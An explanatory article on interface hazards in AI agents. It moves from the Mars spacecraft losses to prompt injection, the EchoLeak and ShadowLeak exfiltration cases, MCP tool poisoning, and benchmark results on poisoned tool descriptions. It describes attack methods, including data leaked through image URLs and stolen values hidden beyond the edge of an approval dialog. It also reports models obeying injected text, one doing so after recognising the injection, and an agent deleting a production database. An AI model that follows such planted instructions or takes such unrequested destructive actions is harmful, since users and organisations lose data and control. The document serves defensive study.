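# Interface hazards in AI agents: failures between models, tools and data

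## What is an interface hazard, and where are the interfaces in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. It acts through tools, which are functions or services such as a search engine, a database query or an email sender. A company that wants an agent to manage its staff's calendars might combine parts from several suppliers, none of which designed the whole system: a model from one firm, calendar and email services from another, and linking code written by volunteers. It would then add its own data and passwords.

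An interface hazard is a condition that can lead to harm because of how a system's parts connect, even if each part meets its own specification. The idea is much older than AI agents. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, give an example from the coast of Washington State, where people depend on car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them, although no component of the cars had failed.

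### What it means for a part to work

Engineers use "failure" in a narrow sense. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it as a component not performing, or being unable to perform, its intended function. The component's own requirements determine that function, so a part "works" if it meets its specification, even if the specified behavior does damage in the larger system. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

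Leveson makes the same distinction between types of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts break, often at random, and one breakage may set off others. In a component interaction accident, the harm comes from how the parts interact, and every part may meet its requirements. An interface hazard is the standing condition that makes an interaction accident possible. The rental cars had this hazard from the day the company fitted the device, although the accident didn't happen until a car travelled by ferry.

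Better parts therefore don't necessarily make a system safer. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its requirements over time and under given conditions. A more reliable anti-theft device would have been more likely to strand the cars, because the device was meeting its requirements when it stranded them.

The definition also implies that no behaviour can count as a failure unless somebody has stated or assumed a requirement. This is rarely a problem for a valve or a brake, since somebody always has a requirement in mind. But a language model's developer seldom writes down what the model must do with a particular piece of text, and without such a requirement it is unclear what it would mean for the model to have worked.

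### Two lost spacecraft

NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within about ten weeks in 1999. Both belonged to the same programme, under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and its prime contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. In each case, one part passed a signal or a number to another, which misinterpreted it. The cases differ in what the engineers had written down beforehand.

Mars Climate Orbiter steadied itself with spinning flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove their built-up momentum. Each firing pushed the craft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to estimate the trajectory. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the values as newton-seconds and so underestimated each impulse by a factor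 of 4.45, the number of newtons in one pound-force. The craft's lopsided solar array also made firings 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over nine months. The last planned course correction aimed for a first closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Calculations after the loss put the actual figure at 57 kilometres, and the craft could not have survived below about 80.

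The written specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software correctly required metric units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives the failure to use them as the root cause, but much of the report concerns the checks that might have caught the error. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end against the specification. The spacecraft also calculated the velocity changes, in the right units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigation team did not know this until long after launch. An early comparison with the ground software's figures might have exposed the error. When the team began to use the software's files in April 1999, odd data appeared within a week, and the engineers pursued it by email instead of through the formal reporting procedure. NASA (2009), in a safety bulletin, concluded that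 neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification.

Under the strict definition, this was a component failure, since the ground software broke a rule that applied to it. The interface made the failure fatal because one team passed another a number without a unit, and the receiving software would have accepted a number in any unit.

Mars Polar Lander is the harder case. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. On that signal the flight software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. The trouble began much higher up. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructs the probable sequence:

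1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres. Ground tests showed that the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false contact signal, lasting on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always register, and one between 10 and 20 would register if the timing was unlucky.
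3. Once the software had registered a touchdown, it kept that result in memory.
4. At 40 metres the software gained permission to act on a touchdown. First it checked for broken sensors, by looking for any that read positive at that moment. The jolt had long passed, so the sensors read correctly and passed the check.
5. The software now held a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and it cut the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and struck the surface at about 22 metres per second.

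This cause is probable rather than certain because the project, to save money, sent no telemetry during the descent. The board could not rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one. Later tests support its conclusion. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister craft in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one false signal lasted long enough to have shut the engines down.

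Someone had anticipated the danger. The lander's system-level requirements said not to use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. JPL's board found that this requirement was missing from the software requirements specification, the document the programmers worked from, although the other touchdown requirements were included. Even the original requirement gave no reason and did not mention false signals. Another requirement was to start sampling early to keep the load on the processor even. The programmers followed their specification. The unit tests did not catch the omission because they were designed to verify stated requirements. One extra line of code to reset the stored result would have prevented the shutdown, and the next lander's software included it.

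Leveson cites this loss as a pure interaction accident, in which the legs and the software both performed as specified. JPL's report describes software errors and says that the software did not behave as intended. Both descriptions are right, because the software met the software specification but violated the system-level one. Whether a component "worked" can therefore depend on which specification it is checked against, which matters when a supplier reports that its own component performed correctly.

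The orbiter's interface was specified but not checked. A unit label on the number, or a test that compared one file with the specification, would have saved the orbiter. The specification given to the lander's programmers left out the crucial rule about the sensor signal, so they could not have found the flaw by comparing their code with it. Finding it required knowing what the legs would do to the sensors and what the software would then do with the signal, and different people knew these two things. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. The flaw was found by luck after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out anyway.

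### Why engineers began to analyse whole systems

American engineers had learned a version of this lesson forty years earlier. When contractors developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole system. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) recounts that many interface problems went unnoticed until it was too late. Of the 71 Atlas F missiles, four blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. The air force had habitually blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so with unmanned missiles. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management, and the next missile, Minuteman, became the first weapon with a formal, contractual system safety programme.

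Leveson argues that software has made the problem much more common. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses: the two Mars craft, the first Ariane 5 rocket, a Milstar satellite left in a useless orbit, and the SOHO solar observatory, with which controllers lost contact for four months. She concludes that accidents involving software usually arise from interactions among components, most of which operated according to their specifications. On Ariane 5, the main and backup guidance computers both shut themselves down, as designed, when they received the same unexpected input. The backup would have helped if the main computer had suffered a random hardware fault, but both computers contained the design decision that caused the shutdown.

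Leveson draws on five accidents and her wide knowledge of others, not on a count of all software accidents. Two of the five also involve an ordinary mistake inside one part. The orbiter had a units error, and an engineer entered a wrong constant into the Milstar launcher's software. It seems safe to say that "many" software accidents are interface failures, but whether "most" are depends on how one classifies cases like the orbiter, where a part broke its specification and nobody was checking at the boundary.

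The theoretical argument is perhaps stronger than the tally. Leveson and Thomas set out the conditions under which engineers can study the parts of a system separately and then add up the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. The system must have no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to examine interactions in pairs. Older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software-heavy systems often do not. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the control of the whole system. An AI agent is a particularly bad fit for part-by-part study because it is by definition a feedback loop.

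### One turn of the loop

The example in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a small calendar agent, shows where the boundaries lie. The agent has one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send email. When a new entry clashes with an old one, the agent is supposed to resolve the clash and notify the people concerned.

A turn begins in the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, parses its output, runs tool calls and manages the context. The context is all the text the model reads at one step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, any documents and the results of earlier calls. There are two boundaries here: from document to model, and from description to model. Outsiders may have written some of the document text, such as the title of a meeting invitation, and it sits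 in the same stream as the instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The model gets its information about what each tool is for from the tool descriptions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *TRUSTDESC* that the model cannot see a tool's code and relies entirely on the description when it picks one.

The model then produces text. If it selects a tool, the text names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as an event and its new start time, in an agreed format. This is the boundary from model to harness. The harness has to recognise the request, parse it and act on it, because the model does not run anything itself.

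The next boundary is from harness to tool. The harness passes the arguments to the tool's code, which is often a wrapper, meaning code that adapts an existing service so that an agent can call it. The wrapper turns the arguments into a request the calendar service accepts and attaches a credential, such as an access token. At the boundary from credential to service, the service checks that the token is valid and permits this kind of action, but it does not receive the conversation that led to the request.

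Last, the result passes from the tool to the model. The harness adds it to the context, perhaps after shortening it, and the next turn begins. Once a tool's output is in the context, it can influence all the model's later reasoning, as Doshi and colleagues point out, so a mistake at this boundary can cause errors in later steps.

Different parties usually build the two sides of each boundary, and what they have agreed in writing varies a great deal.

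| Boundary | Who usually builds the first side | Who usually builds the second side | What the written rules tend to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document to model | Anyone who can write to the inbox, calendar or web page | Model developer | Little or nothing |
| Description to model | Tool developer | Model developer | The layout of the description, with its meaning in free text |
| Model to harness | Model developer | Harness developer, often using a framework (a reusable library for building harnesses) | The format of a call |
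| Harness to tool | Harness developer | Tool developer, or the author of a wrapper around another firm's service | Names and types of arguments, less often units or meaning |
| Credential to service | The deployer (whoever puts the agent to use) or the user who grants access | Service operator | Which kinds of action the credential allows |
| Tool to model | Tool developer | Model developer, with the harness developer deciding how much to keep | The form of the result |

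The call format is the easiest of these to enforce, because a harness can reject a malformed request. But a well-formed call can still contain wrong arguments. A tool whose input rules require "a number" without specifying the unit has the same weakness as the orbiter's file, and a harness that checks only types will accept a number in the wrong unit.

Doshi and colleagues' example fails the same way the lander did. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent proposes moving the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's notification email discloses the details of the appointment to the user's colleagues. The example is hypothetical and involves no attacker. The listing tool returned the details of the events, as it should, and the email tool sent the message it received. Without a rule that private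 details from the listing tool must not flow into the email tool, no component had a specification to violate. One can still blame the model for poor judgment, and Doshi and colleagues do allow for model mistakes.

### How the Model Context Protocol lists and calls tools

Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. Ye and colleagues describe three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a coding program. The server is a separate program that offers one or more tools; the file-system server they mention offers 14. The client runs inside the host and communicates with a server, and one host can manage several clients.

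The client first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The application loads this material into the model's context. When the model produces a request for a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server. The server runs its code and returns the result, which the application passes to the model.

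MCP therefore standardises the form of what crosses several of the boundaries in the table, but much less of the content. Nothing in the exchange just described compares a tool's description with its code, and Ye and colleagues observe that current tool design relies on the assumption that the two agree. Doshi and colleagues add that the protocol's annotations about a tool's behaviour are minimal and optional, and that MCP's own guidance is for clients to treat tools as untrusted. A client thus cannot reliably tell from the protocol whether a result is confidential or its source trustworthy.

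The standard also lets an author write a server once and have it run in many applications, and there are now thousands of servers to choose from. The author of a calendar server does not know which other tools will share the model's context, and the maker of the host does not know which servers its customers will add. Each is responsible for one component, much as the Atlas engineers were. A deployer who installs a calendar server from one author and an email server from another may be the first person to run the two together.

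## How can text in a document act as an instruction to an agent?

The boundary between documents and the model has fewer written rules than any other in an agent, and almost anyone can write text that crosses it. For example, a recruiter might use a language model to screen applicants. The software instructs the model to judge whether each CV meets the job's requirements, but one candidate has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that line, the candidate has given an instruction to a system they could not log in to. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

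### One stream of text

If the recruiter's system is an agent, the planted line takes effect as follows.

1. The harness fetches the CV and joins its text to the recruiter's instruction. It may put markers around the CV to show where it begins and ends, but the markers are more text.
2. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which it divides text, and predicts what comes next. Its developers trained it to follow instructions that it meets in this sequence, which is why people can direct it in ordinary language.
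3. The sequence contains two instructions, one from the recruiter and one from the candidate. The model may have learned to favour the first, but nothing in the system forces it to.
4. If the model's output is a request to move the candidate to the interview list, the harness runs it with the recruiter's credentials.
5. The planted line is usually still in the context on the next turn.

Much of this also applies to a chatbot, where the harm may be limited to a misleading answer, but an agent acts on that answer in the fourth step.

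Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough to carry the planted text, which can also arrive in a web page, an email, a shared document or the data a tool returns. A person may be unable to see it, for example because it is white on a white background. Tool descriptions can also carry instructions, as can images, audio and video if the model accepts them.

Making the model ignore documents would not solve the problem. Microsoft points out that people give a model text in order to influence its output, and that a summary that did not depend on the document would be useless. Microsoft therefore treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data leaving the organisation or an action the user did not intend. This distinction is sensible but awkward to write into a specification, because a user who asks an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox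 wants it to act on text that other people wrote. The agent has to work out which requests the user would endorse.

### The comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was given a sentence to translate and followed instructions in the sentence instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this "prompt injection" and explained that it mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to disclose its instructions and make threats.

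Willison took the name from SQL injection, a weakness in programs that query databases using the language SQL. A careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's username into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, perhaps deleting a table. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program supplies the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, even if it looks like a command.

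Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and others for data. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but text planted in the data could still act as an instruction. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after the first post, Willison admitted to knowing how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the first post saying that separate inputs were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on current models.

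David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix. A database engine executes instructions and stores or looks up data, and a parameterised query works by enforcing that existing distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for suspicious text, but in David C's view these methods impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, so they make an attack harder without ruling it out.

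The NCSC piece instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something its requester had no right to ask for. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C describes a language model as "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume it will sometimes obey the wrong party and limit what it can do when that happens. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

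Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, so a model that predicts tokens might still learn to tell a recruiter's instruction from a candidate's, though it may not do so reliably enough to guarantee safety. David C makes the more careful claim that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as SQL injection. Microsoft also distinguishes defences that lower the odds of an attack from those that rule one out, and says that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem. The SQL comparison correctly identifies the cause, which is that a program joins trusted text to untrusted text, but it is misleading about the remedy.

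David C recalls that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and such flaws are now rare. The NCSC fears that organisations are building language models into most applications in the same way, but with no equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

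### When the attacker is not the user

In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considers attacks on the user that arrive in content the application retrieves. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that matters most for agents.

Researchers hid instructions in their own test web pages and opened them with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. Bing Chat followed the instructions and tended to keep following them for the rest of the conversation. It ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden instructions, but it accepted the same sort of instruction from a web page because the filter applied only to what the user typed.

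For riskier experiments, Greshake and colleagues built their own applications on OpenAI's models, with imitation tools for search, email, an address book and memory. In one test, planted text in an email led the assistant to forward that text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same. In another, the model saved planted text in its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it began following the text again. On GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, the attack worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

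These examples don't measure how often the attack succeeds, and the simulated tools returned content that the researchers had prepared. But before most companies had connected a model to their email, the examples showed that the attack was possible.

### EchoLeak, boundary by boundary

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chat messages. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early leak discovered in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which leaked the data if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Six months later, researchers at Aim Security found a way to leak data without a click, which they named EchoLeak.

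*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request sends those details to the attacker.

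Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, traced which safeguard failed at each point in the attack. They worked from public information and did not reproduce it, and Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so the last column below is partly inference.

| Boundary | What the part did | Was that its intended function? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to mailbox | Delivered an email containing only text | Yes |
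| Email to injection filter | Let the email through, because it read like a request to a human colleague | No, although a filter of this kind only lowers the odds |
| Search to context | Placed the email beside internal files because it seemed relevant to the question | Yes |
| Context to model | Followed the email and wrote confidential details into a web address | Unclear: it followed an instruction, but not the user's |
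| Model to output filter | Looked for outside links in their usual form and missed another valid form | No |
| Answer to browser | Loaded an image automatically | Yes |
| Browser to list of permitted sites | Would have blocked an unknown site, but allowed Microsoft's own services | Yes |
| Permitted service to outside server | Fetched the address it received, as it was built to do | Yes |

Two filters failed, so EchoLeak was not a pure interaction accident in Leveson's sense. But they were meant to contain a hazard that working components had created by putting a stranger's email and the company's secrets in one context. Ravia calls the core problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. The search function had no rule against combining untrusted text with trusted data, much as nothing in Doshi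 and colleagues' calendar agent stopped private details from reaching the email tool.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, a month before the public announcement. Customers did not have to install anything. According to Ravia, Aim knew of no setting that administrators could have used to prevent the attack before then, so customers apparently had to rely on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

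Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips the overlooked form of link, and embedded images, from incoming external content. They also cite reports of an option to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Stripping links and images removes one way for data to leave. Only the option to exclude external messages addresses the mixing of sources, but with it Copilot may miss a relevant email from a customer. Microsoft says that it does not rely on blocking every injection and tries to ensure that a successful one does no harm. After another researcher reported an earlier leak through images, the company blocked that technique and looked for variants, but EchoLeak shows how hard it is to find them all.

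Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's official description of the flaw as "AI command injection", a label close to the comparison the NCSC later warned against.

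EchoLeak's novelty is also easy to overstate. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of a leak already familiar from a dozen products, although Reddy and Gujral present it as the point at which prompt injection stopped being theoretical. It stood out because it needed no click and affected an important product. It was a demonstration, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak as a similar leak from ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent's own servers sent the outgoing request, so the victim's browser and company security software might have recorded nothing. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration, with no evidence of a campaign against real users, and OpenAI fixed it in August 2025.

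### How common are real attacks?

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its ten leading risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and based three-quarters of the ranking on the practitioners' vote and one-quarter on the incidents.

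OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. Invicti, which sells security software, accepts this and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if most victims never noticed them. Classification could also lower the count, since the public records describe EchoLeak as an information disclosure, which is a separate entry on OWASP's list. A vulnerability database counts flaws, so its totals are weak evidence of how often anyone exploits them.

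A second OWASP report, on agents, links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* bases its headline on this link, which doesn't measure how many incidents prompt injection caused. Several of the worst cases in the same article had other causes. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library that many agent frameworks use, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

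*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) provides the best measurement of planted text on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

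Site operators, rather than outside attackers, had placed about 81% of this text on their own sites. Another 18% was in material that other organisations had posted, such as job advertisements, and less than 2% was in comments and other contributions from ordinary users. The full dataset added results from two other search services. Common aims across it included protecting content from AI systems, detecting bots and improving somebody's reputation. The most widespread template is just an instruction to return random numbers. The search would have missed planted text that avoids the usual phrases, as the EchoLeak email did, so it probably undercounted the more careful attacks.

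Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted text. Smaller models complied with the planted text in up to 8% of trials when the harness had reduced the page to plain text. When the model received a version that kept the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%. The planted words were the same, so a developer who strips a page's formatting to save space may make the attack easier. The trials used mostly crude text and a task with no tools, so these rates are not estimates of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

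Criminal interest in these attacks is growing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for this purpose. Unlike EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, these reports are evidence of real attempts. They are not yet evidence of losses, which would require a record of an agent making a payment.

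## How can a tool's description misdirect the model?

The harness loads a tool's description into the model's context before the user has asked for anything, and the description stays there even if the agent never uses the tool. A line hidden in a web page, by contrast, affects an agent only if the agent opens the page. The programmer who wrote the description probably thought of it as documentation, but it is also input to the model.

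The model cannot see a tool's code, so it has to rely on the tool's description in place of a specification. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, explain that under the Model Context Protocol the input schema fixes the form of a call and the description has to convey the rest: when to use the tool, what its inputs mean and what effects it will have.

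Wording alone can determine which tool a model runs. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose among servers that did the same job. 72% of the time, it picked the server whose description met the researchers' quality standard, compared with 20% expected by chance. The effect favored careful documentation in that experiment, but a dishonest author can exploit it too.

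### Poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. An attacker publishes a server, and a user installs it alongside trusted ones. The description of one of its tools looks ordinary but includes an instruction about a common task, such as sending email. When the user asks for that task, the model may call a trusted tool for the attacker's purpose or change an argument in a call it was about to make. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run for this to happen, so denying it access to the user's files does little if the planted text can get the model to open them with a trusted tool.

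Other descriptions exaggerate without containing any instruction. Ye and colleagues call this implicit poisoning. Their example involves two real servers, Context7 and exa-mcp-server, which both supply up-to-date documentation for programmers. The exa-mcp-server description recommended its own tool so strongly that a model could choose it even when the user had asked for Context7 by name. Nothing in the example shows an intent to harm, and a vendor might call the text marketing.

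Some evidence of poisoned descriptions comes from outside the laboratory. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites community reports from two public registries of MCP servers, Smithery and Glama. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Neither paper establishes how many users lost anything.

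### Text that changes, and text that people do not see

A tool's description can change after a user has read and approved it, so the model may later read text the user never saw. *ETDI* (2025) describes "rug pull" attacks, in which a provider alters an approved tool. MCP clients typically don't check the full definition again before each call, so if the name and version number stay the same, the user isn't asked to approve the tool again. In the paper's hypothetical example, a wallpaper tool begins to search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds.

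*MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem to the protocol, which has no way to tie an approval to one exact version of a description. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, but a malicious server can leave out the announcement.

Even when a tool's description hasn't changed, a human reviewer may not see all the text the model receives. *MCPThreatHive* mentions zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but still reach the model. Ordinary screen design can also hide text. The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and ask users to confirm operations. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found that some displayed descriptions during setup but not when the agent used the tool. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval dialog included every argument, but users had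 to scroll sideways to read long ones. In their demonstration, the researchers put stolen credentials in the part beyond the edge of the window. Users who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to look there.

### Descriptions that are merely wrong

A tool's description can mislead the model even when no attacker is involved. Shi and colleagues extracted 17,030 pairs of description and code from public MCP servers written in Python, and used a language model to judge whether each pair agreed. In a sample that people had checked, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the description and code agreed. When asked whether they disagreed, it found all of the mismatches but raised many more false alarms. The researchers therefore asked both questions and used a third query to settle conflicts.

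This method flagged 1,907 pairs, or 11.2%, and 775 of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged pair. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The researchers then checked 200 flagged pairs and 200 unflagged ones by hand. Eight of the flagged pairs were consistent, and five of the unflagged ones were not. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches is closer to 13%. About 8% of the servers account for 60% of the flagged tools, so a deployer's exposure depends heavily on which servers it installs.

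One tool in the collection was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. According to its description, a third required the user to approve each order before it went to a trading exchange, but the code submitted orders without approval.

The trading tool is an interface hazard of the kind that the lost Mars craft illustrate. Its code can submit orders correctly, but a model that trusts the description can reasonably leave the confirmation to the tool, and the user then gets no chance to stop the order. Descriptions that promised something the code didn't provide, as this one does, were the most common type of mismatch in the collection, at 35% of cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers describe what they hope to build. Others may have changed the code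 and forgotten to update the description.

### Tests in which the tools really ran

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often poisoned descriptions succeed when an agent has working tools. Each test connected an agent to two MCP servers, an honest one with five tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web, and another that supplied the poisoned tool. The agent could read a folder containing a fake secret, and a "canary" server logged any request to the address that stood in for the attacker's. The user always asked for something harmless.

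The researchers combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 configurations (11 frameworks and a baseline with no framework), and ran the resulting 9,720 test cells in July 2026. The attack succeeded in 2,113 cells and failed in 7,102, a success rate of 22.9%. The other 505 cells gave no verdict, either because of an error or because a framework did not support the model.

Attack success depended strongly on the model. Claude Fable 5 complied in 2 of 465 cells (0.4%), and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 8 of 530 and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 complied ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and made the call anyway. Anthropic's newer models resisted better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Several of the tested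 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, now have successors from Anthropic and OpenAI, so these rates do not describe the newest systems.

Frameworks made much less difference on average. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli also inspected the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks the content of descriptions before passing them to the model. But individual models varied more across those nine configurations, with the highest and lowest rates about 10 percentage points apart for a typical model and 36.5 points apart for Llama 4 Maverick. A developer using a particular model therefore can't assume that the framework is irrelevant.

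Two frameworks had lower rates because of design choices that had nothing to do with tool poisoning:

- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of an honest tool. Willison had warned in April 2025 that one server could intercept calls to another. Registration failed, so 250 cells counted as resistant although the model had never run. Without those cells, the rate would be 25.0%, close to the middle of the other nine.
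- **AG2 (4.6%)** has an executor, the part that runs the model's tool calls, that rarely completed the outgoing request. The models still asked for it. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security, since another way of connecting the tools would let the calls through.

Other frameworks might also give some accidental protection in ordinary use. In five of them, the adapters would have failed or dropped one of the tools when names clashed, so the researchers' own code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious tool. One of the five, smolagents, had the highest rate of all, 34.4%, which the researchers attribute to the way it presents tools to the model as Python code.

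Huang and colleagues conclude instead that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They compared finished applications, which may have approval dialogs and other safeguards that a framework lacks. But six of their seven clients ran the same model, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much the model matters.

### What counted as a success

Shaikh and Montaruli group their 2,113 successes by strength of evidence. The last column below shows each group as a share of the 9,215 cells that produced a verdict.

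| Evidence | Cells | Share of successes | Share of cells with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canary server received the fake secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The canary server received a request, but not the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent a tool call that served the attack, but the canary server received nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

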